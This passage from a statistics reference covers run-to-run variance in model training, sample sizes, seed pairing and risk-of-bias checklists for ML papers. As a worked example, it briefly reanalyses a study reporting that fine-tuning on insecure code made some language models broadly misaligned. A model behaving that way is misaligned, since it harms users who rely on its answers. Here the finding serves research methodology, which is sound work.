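Training a model costs far more than generating an answer. If a run costs as much as *c* answers, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to collect (*σ*ₐ/*σ*ᵣ)√*c* answers from each model. If *σ*ₐ/*σ*ᵣ is 8 and a run costs as much as 10,000 answers, that comes to 8 × 100, or 800, answers per model. A team already collecting more than that would do better to put the extra money toward another run.

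One run per arm also gives no estimate of *σ*ᵣ, so the 7.3 points above relied on an assumed value. Two runs per arm give an estimate, but it is so imprecise that a 95% confidence interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the difference. That multiplier falls to 2.3 with five runs per arm and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

### A formula for the number of runs

To plan an experiment, researchers choose the smallest difference they want to detect, Δ, and the power, the probability of detecting that difference if it exists. If the scores have a standard deviation of *σ* between runs and each arm has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the arms' mean scores is *σ*√(2/*n*).

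A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a difference significant when the estimate is more than *z*₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the estimate would pass the threshold only half of the time. To pass it more often, the true difference must lie a further *z*₂ standard errors above the threshold, where *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. So Δ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)*σ*√(2/*n*), which rearranges to:

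*n* = 2 ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) *σ* / Δ)²

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. In small experiments, the uncertainty about *σ* adds roughly one more run per arm.

Two publications applied this formula to language models in 2026. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used 90% power and the standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three Greek models. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on one or a few GPUs, used 80% power and a standard deviation of 5 points. The table makes the two calculations comparable.

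| Calculation | Difference to detect | Runs per arm, 80% power | Runs per arm, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*σ* = 4.4) | 6.3 points | 8 | 11 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*σ* = 4.4) | 3.2 points | 30 | 40 |
| Verma (*σ* = 5) | 5 points | 16 | 22 |
| Verma (*σ* = 5) | 3 points | 44 | 59 |
| Verma (*σ* = 5) | 2 points | 99 | 132 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not have the budget for either 11 or 40 runs per arm. Verma remarks that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, though many published gains from reinforcement learning are about 2 points. But less variable experiments need fewer runs. Several recent reinforcement learning studies found standard deviations below 1 point. With *σ* = 0.8, this formula gives three runs per arm as enough to detect a 2-point difference, or about four after allowing for the small sample.

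The calculation depends on an accurate value of *σ*. Verma stresses that it must be the spread between independent runs of one recipe. The variation between successive checkpoints of a single run and the sampling error of the test are different quantities. The spread of observed scores already includes test noise, so adding that noise again would count it twice. In the example with 1,000 answers per model, *σ* is √(25 + 1.6), or 5.2 points, and detecting the 6-point difference with 80% power would take 12 runs per arm.

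Researchers can sometimes reduce *σ* instead of adding runs. Verma reports that runs using a compressed 4-bit number format had about a third of the standard deviation of runs in the usual 16-bit format, which cut the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. Establishing a ratio like this takes many runs. If the two formats were equally variable, five runs in each would still show one standard deviation at least three times the other about 6% of the time.

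### Estimating the spread from a few runs

The number of runs needed grows with the square of *σ*, so uncertainty about *σ* produces even greater uncertainty about the number of runs. The three Greek models give an interval for *σ* of 2.3 to 27.7 points. Over that interval, the experiment that Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated would need 11 runs per arm might need as few as 3 or as many as 407.

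*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows how a small pilot study can lead a team to plan too few runs. In its example, the difference is 0.9 standard deviations, which takes 17 runs per arm to detect with 80% power in a one-sided test. A five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by about 6% on average, and can easily underestimate it by 40%. A team whose estimate was 40% too low would plan for 7 runs per arm and have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

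The choice of statistical test also matters when there are few runs. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs on the simulated robot HalfCheetah and found a significant difference (*p* = 0.031), although both sets came from the same program with the same settings. To estimate each test's false positive rate, they repeatedly split 42 runs of a single algorithm at random into two groups and counted how often the test found a difference.

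With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a difference where none existed about 10% of the time, twice the nominal rate. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, and five scores are too few to represent the range a recipe might produce. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, had a false positive rate only slightly above 5%. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, a significance level stricter than 5%, at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main study than the sample-size formula suggests. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

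That advice is hard to follow when a pilot of 20 runs costs more than the whole budget. Krishnamachari, who has cheaper computing experiments in mind, sets a practical minimum of 10 runs and considers 30 comfortable. A team that can afford only three or five runs can still do a valid test, but it should expect to detect only large differences and not treat a non-significant result as evidence that two recipes are equal.

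### Averages when some runs collapse

A single collapsed run can distort an average. If eight runs score 74, 75, 75, 76, 76, 77, 78 and 20, their mean is 68.9, more than five points from any score. Krishnamachari recommends reporting the median alongside the mean for data with outliers, and here the median is 75.5.

Reinforcement learning researchers often use the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. In this example it drops 20, 74, 77 and 78 and averages the other four, which also gives 75.5. It uses more of the data than the median. When scores are normally distributed and there are many runs, matching the precision of the ordinary mean takes about 20% more runs with the interquartile mean and over 50% more with the median.

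These robust averages describe a typical run, so they can hide occasional collapses. A recipe that never collapses could have the same interquartile mean as the recipe above. Papers should therefore report the number of collapsed runs alongside any robust average. The problem is acute with only three runs, because the median stays the same however low the worst run scores. The Greek models had a median of 76.2 and a mean of 73.8, but one model scored 68.7, which a reader could not tell from the median alone.

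A robust average can also hide rare successes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each on a new task. Only 15 reached 30% accuracy on the hardest version of the task, and the best reached 50%. A team that trained five such networks would have about a three in four chance of seeing none reach 30%, and might conclude that the recipe cannot produce one that does.

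### When no run fails

Safety researchers often care about failures that they hope never to see. Suppose they decide in advance what counts as a failed run, for example a model that gives harmful answers to more than 1% of test questions, and then observe no failures in *n* runs. If the recipe fails in a share *q* of all runs, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* for which this probability is still 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

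*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the share of runs that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A training recipe that produces one well-behaved model could still fail almost every time, and one that produces ten in a row could still fail in a quarter of its runs.

The same arithmetic gives a much lower limit when applied to answers instead of runs. If a single model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 questions, its true rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.3%. But the model comes from only one run, so the upper limit on the share of runs that fail is still 95%.

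Five runs per arm can also be too few to compare how often each arm fails. If the baseline fails in three of five runs and the new method in none of five, an exact test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 0.17. The baseline would have to fail in four of the five for the difference to reach the 5% level (*p* = 0.048). Reducing each run to pass or fail discards information, so it usually helps to compare the measured rates of harmful answers as well.

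### Using the same seeds in both arms

If each seed serves both arms, the researcher can calculate a difference for each seed and average those differences. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the two arms' scores across seeds. If both arms have standard deviation *σ*, the average difference over *n* seeds has this variance:

2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*

When the correlation *ρ* between paired runs is 0.9, five shared seeds give as precise a comparison as 50 unmatched runs per arm. When *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to ten unmatched runs per arm, and when it is zero, to five. If the correlation is negative, sharing seeds makes the comparison less precise.

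Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured this correlation in a simulated economy where a government learns a tax policy for 100 households. Sharma trained the government with and without the option of a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both, and found correlations from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Ignoring the pairing widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which is compatible with no effect.

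Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one, with or without the basic income. The seed therefore has a lasting effect on both arms.

Neural network training often lacks such an influence. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, slightly altered one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing even a single weight early in training reliably sent the copies to different solutions. Similarly, Jordan found that two image classifiers whose initial weights were identical except for one disagreed on 5.14% of their predictions, compared with 5.19% for two classifiers with different seeds.

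A new training method changes far more than one weight at the first step. If changing one weight already removes almost all the similarity that a shared seed creates, *ρ* should be close to zero for networks trained from scratch. It may be higher in fine-tuning, since Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

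The correlation should also be higher when the arms differ only slightly. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) simulates an intervention to prevent maternal deaths and shows a higher correlation between seed-matched results when the intervention reached 10% of the population than when it reached 90%. Matching every random event individually gave higher correlations than only sharing the seed.

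A shared seed is most useful when it controls something that still affects the results after the two arms' training runs diverge. For instance, if the seed selects the training examples, a lucky selection can benefit both arms however differently their training unfolds. A shared pretrained checkpoint has the same effect on a larger scale.

When *ρ* is zero, pairing doesn't increase the variance, but it typically widens the confidence interval in a small study, so Sharma's claim that it has no downside is not quite right. Five pairs give only five differences to estimate the spread from, so the interval extends 2.8 standard errors either side, compared with 2.3 for five unmatched runs per arm. The paired interval is then typically narrower only if *ρ* exceeds about 0.3. With 22 pairs, as in Sharma's study, pairing widens the interval by only about 3% when *ρ* is zero. A team with few runs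 should choose its analysis before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could calculate both and report the more favourable one.

### Repeating only the last stage

When full retraining takes too much compute, a team can repeat the final stage several times from one checkpoint. This is the right design for testing a claim about that checkpoint, such as that a certain kind of safety training makes it less harmful, but it doesn't measure the variation from earlier stages.

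Yang and Park pretrained networks with 278 different seeds on statements relating 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without showing the networks a map. They then fine-tuned the networks to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On the hardest test, which mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the seeds, although the networks' pretraining errors all lay within a 5% band.

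Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks 14 times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% to 90% of the variance in the results. A team that repeated only the fine-tuning would therefore have measured between a tenth and a quarter of the variance, and its standard errors would have been too small by a factor of two to three. The choice of networks may exaggerate the role of pretraining, because the seven came from every level of performance, whereas more than three quarters of the 278 were at the lowest level. Because the networks were tiny and the task artificial, the result shows that the earlier stages can dominate the variance but doesn't provide an estimate for a large language model.

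Low pretraining error did not identify the good checkpoints either. Of the 27 networks with the lowest error, only two were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as expected by chance.

A team that can obtain several pretrained checkpoints should usually spread its fine-tuning runs across them. Suppose pretraining accounts for 80% of the variance. The average of ten fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint then has 82% of the variance of a single complete run, while the average of one run from each of ten checkpoints has 10%. Running both arms from every checkpoint can further reduce the variance of the comparison. Such checkpoints exist for some small models. Yang and Park used versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, that had each been pretrained several times with different seeds.

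### Borrowing the spread from other runs

A team that can't repeat its main experiment can estimate *σ* from similar ones. Three runs of one recipe give a 95% interval for *σ* that extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Averaging the variances of six related recipes, with three runs each, narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 1.7 times the estimate.

As a rough test, if the borrowed *σ* of 5.2 points applies, two single runs must differ by more than 1.96 × 5.2 × √2, or about 14 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Many emergent misalignment effects would be large enough, but most differences between competing training methods would not.

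Borrowing a spread estimate from other recipes works only if the recipes have similar spreads. Verma found a threefold difference in spread between two number formats, which is a reason to doubt that they do, and a recipe that occasionally collapses may have a much larger spread than similar recipes. The team should therefore borrow from recipes that resemble the new one in model, training method and outcome measured, and should not, for example, use the spread in mathematics scores to estimate the spread in harmful answers.

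Another option is to give each run a different level of the treatment. Hurlbert, who coined the term pseudoreplication, later pointed out that some experiments without repeated treatments allow valid tests. For example, a team could train eight models, each with a different share of insecure code in its data, and fit a straight line to their rates of harmful answers. No two models receive the same treatment, but their scatter around the line gives an estimate of the between-run variance. If the true relationship is curved, the curve will add to the scatter, and the estimate will tend to be too high.

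### Repeating the experiment with smaller models

A team can run dozens of seeds on a smaller model, but the spread may not match that of the larger model. In Jordan's BERT experiments, the observed standard deviation was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. A team that used the smaller model to plan how many runs it needed to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power would choose 3 per arm, but would need 20 for the larger model.

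The error can also go the other way. In the speech recognition experiments of Ginjala and colleagues, the smaller system had the wider spread on unfamiliar recordings, though they ran the larger one only three times. Because there is evidence in both directions, researchers cannot apply a standard correction for size. They could measure the spread at two or three sizes small enough to run repeatedly, use any trend to predict the spread at the large size, and check that prediction with a second run of the large model. One extra run is a weak check, but it could reveal a large discrepancy. If the spread at the large size is 2 points, two runs will differ by more than 5.5 points only about 5% of the time.

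## What should a checklist ask in place of the randomization questions?

A checklist for training experiments should ask whether the arms were comparable and whether the researchers chose which runs to report after seeing the scores. Variation between runs also matters, but it makes results imprecise rather than biased, so it should affect only how certain reviewers are. Reviewers in machine learning and laboratory biology have adapted medical tools to experiments with nearly identical units, and their choices help show which questions are worth keeping.

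### RoB-Route

In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) reviewed 2,289 papers on routing, in which an AI system sends each input to only part of a model, or to one of several models or agents. They found no standard risk-of-bias tool for papers on machine learning methods, so they built one, RoB-Route. Like RoB 2, it has signalling questions, fixed algorithms and three grades of risk, but none of its six domains concerns random allocation.

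| Domain | What reviewers check | Counts towards the overall judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Whether the comparison is fair, for example in computing budget | Yes |
| Variability | Whether the paper shows how results vary across runs or seeds | No |
| Outcome reporting | Whether the paper gives both quality and efficiency | Yes |
| Attribution | Whether removing or replacing the router shows that it caused the gain | Yes |
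| Evaluation data | Whether test questions leaked into the training data | No |
| Reproducibility | Whether others could repeat the work | No |

Mai and colleagues counted only the three domains they considered directly tied to the reported comparison. A paper is at high risk overall if any of the three is at high risk, and at low risk only if all three are at low risk. A paper with one run per arm can therefore get the best overall grade.

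Of the 2,184 papers with an empirical comparison, 51% were at low risk, 10% raised some concerns and 38% were at high risk. Only 25% reported repeated runs, seeds or intervals for their main comparisons. The share that repeated their training may be even lower, because an interval calculated from one model's answers would also count.

The baseline domain comes closest to the concern behind the randomization questions. In this domain, 12% of papers were at high risk, mostly because the comparison did not account for an advantage of the new method, such as a larger budget or more tuning. Under outcome reporting, 184 papers showed results only for selected settings, which resembles reporting only selected runs.

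RoB-Route is still largely untested, and nobody has validated it outside this review. In a pilot on 48 papers, two automated evaluations agreed on 88% of the baseline judgements and 77% of the overall judgements, but automated evaluations may share the same mistakes. The researchers themselves audited the judgements on 60 papers and found that 93% of those judgements followed the scoring rules.

Rezaee, who examined whether language models can replace specialized networks, rated the 43 studies behind the review's main conclusions with different criteria, called SRB-6, so readers cannot directly compare the two reviews' ratings.

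### Mice and cell cultures

Laboratory animals are more alike than patients but less alike than copies of a checkpoint. Mice in one experiment are often the same sex, genetically similar and kept in the same conditions. *SYRCLE's risk of bias tool for animal studies* (Hooijmans, Rovers and colleagues, 2014) adapts the predecessor of RoB 2 to animal experiments. It keeps the questions on random allocation and concealment. It adds one on whether the groups were similar at the start, because animal experiments are usually small and researchers often don't randomize.

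Another new question is whether the researchers placed the cages at random. Cages at the top of a rack can be 5°C warmer than those at the bottom, and temperature can change how toxic a drug is. If all the treated mice are on the top shelf, the heat could look like an effect of the drug. A training experiment can be distorted in the same way if all the runs of one method are on a computing cluster with a different software version from the rest.

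SYRCLE's tool also covers unit-of-analysis errors. If all the mice in a cage eat the same treated food, the experimental unit is the cage, so counting each mouse separately is pseudoreplication.

Reviewers have often been unable to answer the concealment question. When Hooijmans and colleagues tried the tool on 32 papers, they rated concealment "unclear" in every one. Twelve years later, *Molecular architecture of GLUT4 trafficking and exocytosis in adipocytes and skeletal muscle* (2026), a review of how fat and muscle cells take up sugar, rated it "unclear" in all 60 of its animal reports, but could rate baseline similarity as low risk in 54 of them.

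The randomization question would be uninformative for identical copies of a checkpoint even if reporting were perfect. This problem is therefore different from the poor reporting that Hooijmans and colleagues blame, which better papers could fix.

*The Tumour-Suppressive Role of miRNA-Loaded MSC-Derived Extracellular Vesicles in Osteosarcoma* (2026), a review of a possible treatment for bone cancer, went further and adapted SYRCLE's tool for cell cultures. It removed the concealment question as inapplicable and kept the one on random allocation, applying it to culture plates and the wells within them. Instead of asking about baseline similarity in general, it asked about the cells' passage number (how often they have been moved to a fresh container), their density and the batch of chemicals. It also added a question on whether the researchers had independently repeated the experiment or only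 taken repeated measurements. The equivalent question in machine learning is whether the researchers trained a second model or only drew more answers from the first.

Random allocation can matter even if every well contains the same cells. The *DRIVER recommendations* from NC3Rs, a British organisation that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, explain that a well's position on the plate, evaporation and handling can all affect the cells. Randomizing the wells protects against differences that arise during the experiment. This reasoning supports randomizing hardware and grading order for training runs, but not concealing the assignment of identical copies.

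A broader tool for cell studies, INVITES-IN, is still under development. According to *A comprehensive item bank of internal validity issues*, reviewers have many tools for such studies but no agreement on which to use. In *Identification of concepts of importance for the assessment of internal validity*, Mathisen, Svendsen and colleagues asked a panel of experts to consider 405 possible items, many from tools for human and animal studies. The panel kept 372, and Mathisen and colleagues conclude that many items apply across study designs.

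This is a reason not to discard medical questions too quickly. But the panel kept 92% of the candidates, so it ruled out very little, and the developers still have to turn the list into a manageable set of criteria. *Proposed Risk of Bias Assessment Tool for In Vitro Antimicrobial Susceptibility Studies* (2026) briefly describes a beta version that covers sample selection and allocation, blinding, missing data and selective reporting, but the description does not mention concealment.

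### Three ways to change the randomization domain

The simplest change would be to mark the randomization domain "not applicable". Reviewers would then not have to rate almost every training experiment at high risk on the grounds that its researchers knew the assignments. But this would depart from RoB 2, in which Higgins and colleagues require reviewers to complete every domain and allow "not applicable" only for some follow-up questions. A larger drawback is that reviewers could skip the domain without checking whether the arms were comparable, and might then give a good rating to a study that tried 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline.

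Reviewers could instead replace the domain with questions about comparability, as Mai and colleagues did with baselines and the bone cancer review did with cell cultures. These questions address confounding directly but, unlike random allocation, cover only the factors that reviewers list. This limitation matters less for training runs than for patients, but only if the researchers publish their configuration files and describe their tuning.

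A third option is to treat between-run variance as imprecision. This fits GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence from high to very low. As Mai and colleagues describe it, GRADE has five domains: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and reporting bias. A RoB 2 judgement contributes only to the first.

The argument for this option is that chance imbalance is not bias. A lucky seed could just as easily have favoured the other arm, and such luck averages out over many studies. RoB 2 does not count chance imbalances between patients as bias, because the confidence interval accounts for them. Treating chance differences between seeds as bias would therefore be inconsistent.

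A single run gives a biased result if the researchers chose it as the best of several. Suppose 100 teams each test a useless method, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. If each team trains one model per arm and publishes the result, the average apparent gain across the 100 papers will be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. If each team instead trains three models with the new method and publishes only the best, the average apparent gain will be about 1.7 points. Averaging over more such papers would not remove this bias. Both sets of papers would look alike because every paper would report one run per arm.

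Imprecise studies can also bias the literature even when no team selects its runs. If journals published only the studies in which the new method came out ahead, the average published gain for a useless method would be 2.3 points with one run per arm and 1.0 point with five. GRADE treats this as reporting bias. Mai and colleagues found that 78.8% of papers from named journals or conferences reported better quality, compared with 73.5% of preprints. A preference for positive results could explain the difference, although the published methods may also have been better.

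The reply does not refute the argument, because variance and selection are different problems. A result is not biased merely because it comes from one run. The best solution is to combine the second and third options, so that reviewers check comparability and selection under risk of bias, and between-run variance under imprecision.

Moving variance to another domain helps only if somebody assesses it there. Mai and colleagues left variability out of their overall risk-of-bias judgement, then rated eight findings with an adapted form of GRADE. The concerns they list for those findings include imprecision, for reasons such as small numbers of papers, but not a lack of repeated runs. A checklist should therefore include a question about run-to-run variance whose answer goes directly into the judgement of imprecision.

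### Six proposed questions

The questions below are this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested them on a set of papers. Reviewers would apply them to one result at a time, using the same five answer options as RoB 2.

| Topic | Question | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Does the claim concern a recipe, and not just one trained model? | If no, skip the other questions |
| Starting model | Did the runs in both arms start from the same model, or did chance decide which starting model each run received? | No: high risk of bias. No information: some concerns |
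| Tuning | Did both arms receive equal tuning effort? | No: high risk of bias. No information: some concerns |
| Seeds | Did the researchers fix the seeds, the number of runs and the checkpoint to be scored before seeing any results? | No, or no information: some concerns |
| Reporting | Does the paper account for every run that the researchers started for this comparison, including failed ones? | No: high risk of bias. No information: some concerns |
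| Unit of analysis | Does the statistical analysis count each run as one observation? | No, or no information: treat the published interval as too narrow. No effect on risk of bias |

The question about what a paper claims comes first because a claim about one finished model does not require a second training run. The reviewer should still check that the researchers did not choose the model using the same test results they report.

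For networks trained from scratch, the answer to the question about the starting model is "yes" if both arms draw their initial weights the same way. If an experiment uses several unequal checkpoints, the question is whether they were randomly allocated to the arms, which is the original sense of randomization. Tuning effort is equal if both arms had the same number of settings to choose from, similar computing budgets and the same rule for choosing the winner. Using one fixed setting for both arms also counts as equal effort, but the result might then hold only at that setting.

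Adding seeds after seeing the results is a fault, but a much less serious one than publishing only the best runs. Suppose a team trains three models per arm, finds no significant difference, adds two more per arm and reports all ten. If the team knows the standard deviation between runs, testing twice raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

The rules for "no information" follow a distinction from Higgins and colleagues. If a question is about signs of a problem, silence means that reviewers have no evidence of one. If it is about something a paper should normally report, silence is itself a reason for concern. The proposed questions are of the second kind, since researchers know how they tuned each arm and how many runs they started. Many papers could therefore be rated "some concerns" at first, much as many animal studies were rated "unclear". Reviewers can avoid some of these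 ratings by answering "probably yes" when the circumstances support it.

The worst answer to the four questions on starting model, tuning, seeds and reporting sets the overall risk of bias. Reviewers should be able to override this rating if they give reasons, because RoB 2 is concerned only with bias large enough to matter. For example, slightly unequal tuning could not plausibly explain a fall in harmful answers from 90% to 5%. Reviewers should report imprecision separately. A single combined score would need a weight for each question, and Hooijmans and colleagues advise against such scores because the weights are hard to justify.

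### The questions applied to two studies

The first example is Schreiber and Goldstein's main finding, that training on insecure code makes some models broadly misaligned. The second is an invented study whose team claims that a new kind of safety training halves harmful answers. The team trained one model with the new method and one with the baseline, both from the same checkpoint. On 2,000 test questions, the new method's model gave harmful answers to 4% and the baseline model to 8%. The team tried 12 settings for the new method and chose between them using a separate set of questions, but used only the published setting for the baseline. The paper gives one seed and does not mention any other runs.

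| Topic | Schreiber and Goldstein | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim concerns a recipe | Yes | Yes |
| Same starting model | Yes | Yes |
| Equal tuning | Probably yes | No |
| Seeds fixed in advance | Probably yes | No information |
| All runs reported | Probably yes | No information |
| Run as unit of analysis | No | No |
| Risk of bias | Low | High |
| Published interval or *p*-value | Too optimistic | Too optimistic |

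Schreiber and Goldstein started both arms from copies of the same model. They set each model's learning rate by established rules of thumb, so there is little reason to suspect that one arm was tuned better. They used seeds 100 and 200 for all 12 models, which would be unlikely if they had chosen seeds that gave favorable results.

They also report 23 of the 24 planned alignment comparisons. The missing one, for Llama-3.1-8B with seed 200, could not change the number of models with consistent emergent misalignment, because a model counted only if both seeds gave a significant result, and seed 100 had shown almost no effect.

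Their significance tests treat each answer as an observation, but a reviewer can make a rough correction by estimating the spread between runs from all the models together. For the 11 models with results for both seeds, the differences between the two effects imply a standard deviation of about 0.53 points for an effect measured with one seed. The average over two seeds then has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.8 points.

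By this standard, the effects are still significant in the two consistent models, at 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.1 for Qwen3-235B. They are also significant in Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, two of the three models that had reached significance with only one seed. But the correction assumes that every model has the same spread, which is doubtful. GPT-OSS-20B would also count as significantly better aligned after training on insecure code, although neither of its own two tests was significant.

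The paper's recommendation to stop training early is a separate claim and needs its own answers to the checklist. Schreiber and Goldstein identified the last safe checkpoint from the same alignment scores that they use as evidence of its safety. The answer to whether the checkpoint was fixed in advance is therefore "no", which raises some concerns. Suppose a model is misaligned at three successive checkpoints, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the tests are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one checkpoint will appear safe. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new sentence openings would remove this selection effect.

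The invented study is at high risk of bias because the team tuned the two recipes unequally, and repeating both with 20 more seeds would not change that rating. If the team had instead tried 12 settings for each recipe, announced one seed for the final comparison in advance and reported both runs, the risk of bias would be low, even with one run per recipe.

The result would still be imprecise. Counting each answer as an observation gives a *p*-value below one in a million for the fall in harmful answers from 8% to 4%. But if that rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points and the *p*-value is about 0.08.

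The team could also keep its original experiment and claim only that its finished model gives fewer harmful answers than the baseline model. The reviewer would then answer "no" to the claim question and skip the others. Because the team chose its settings on separate questions, the 2,000 test answers from each model would be strong evidence for that claim on questions like those in the test.
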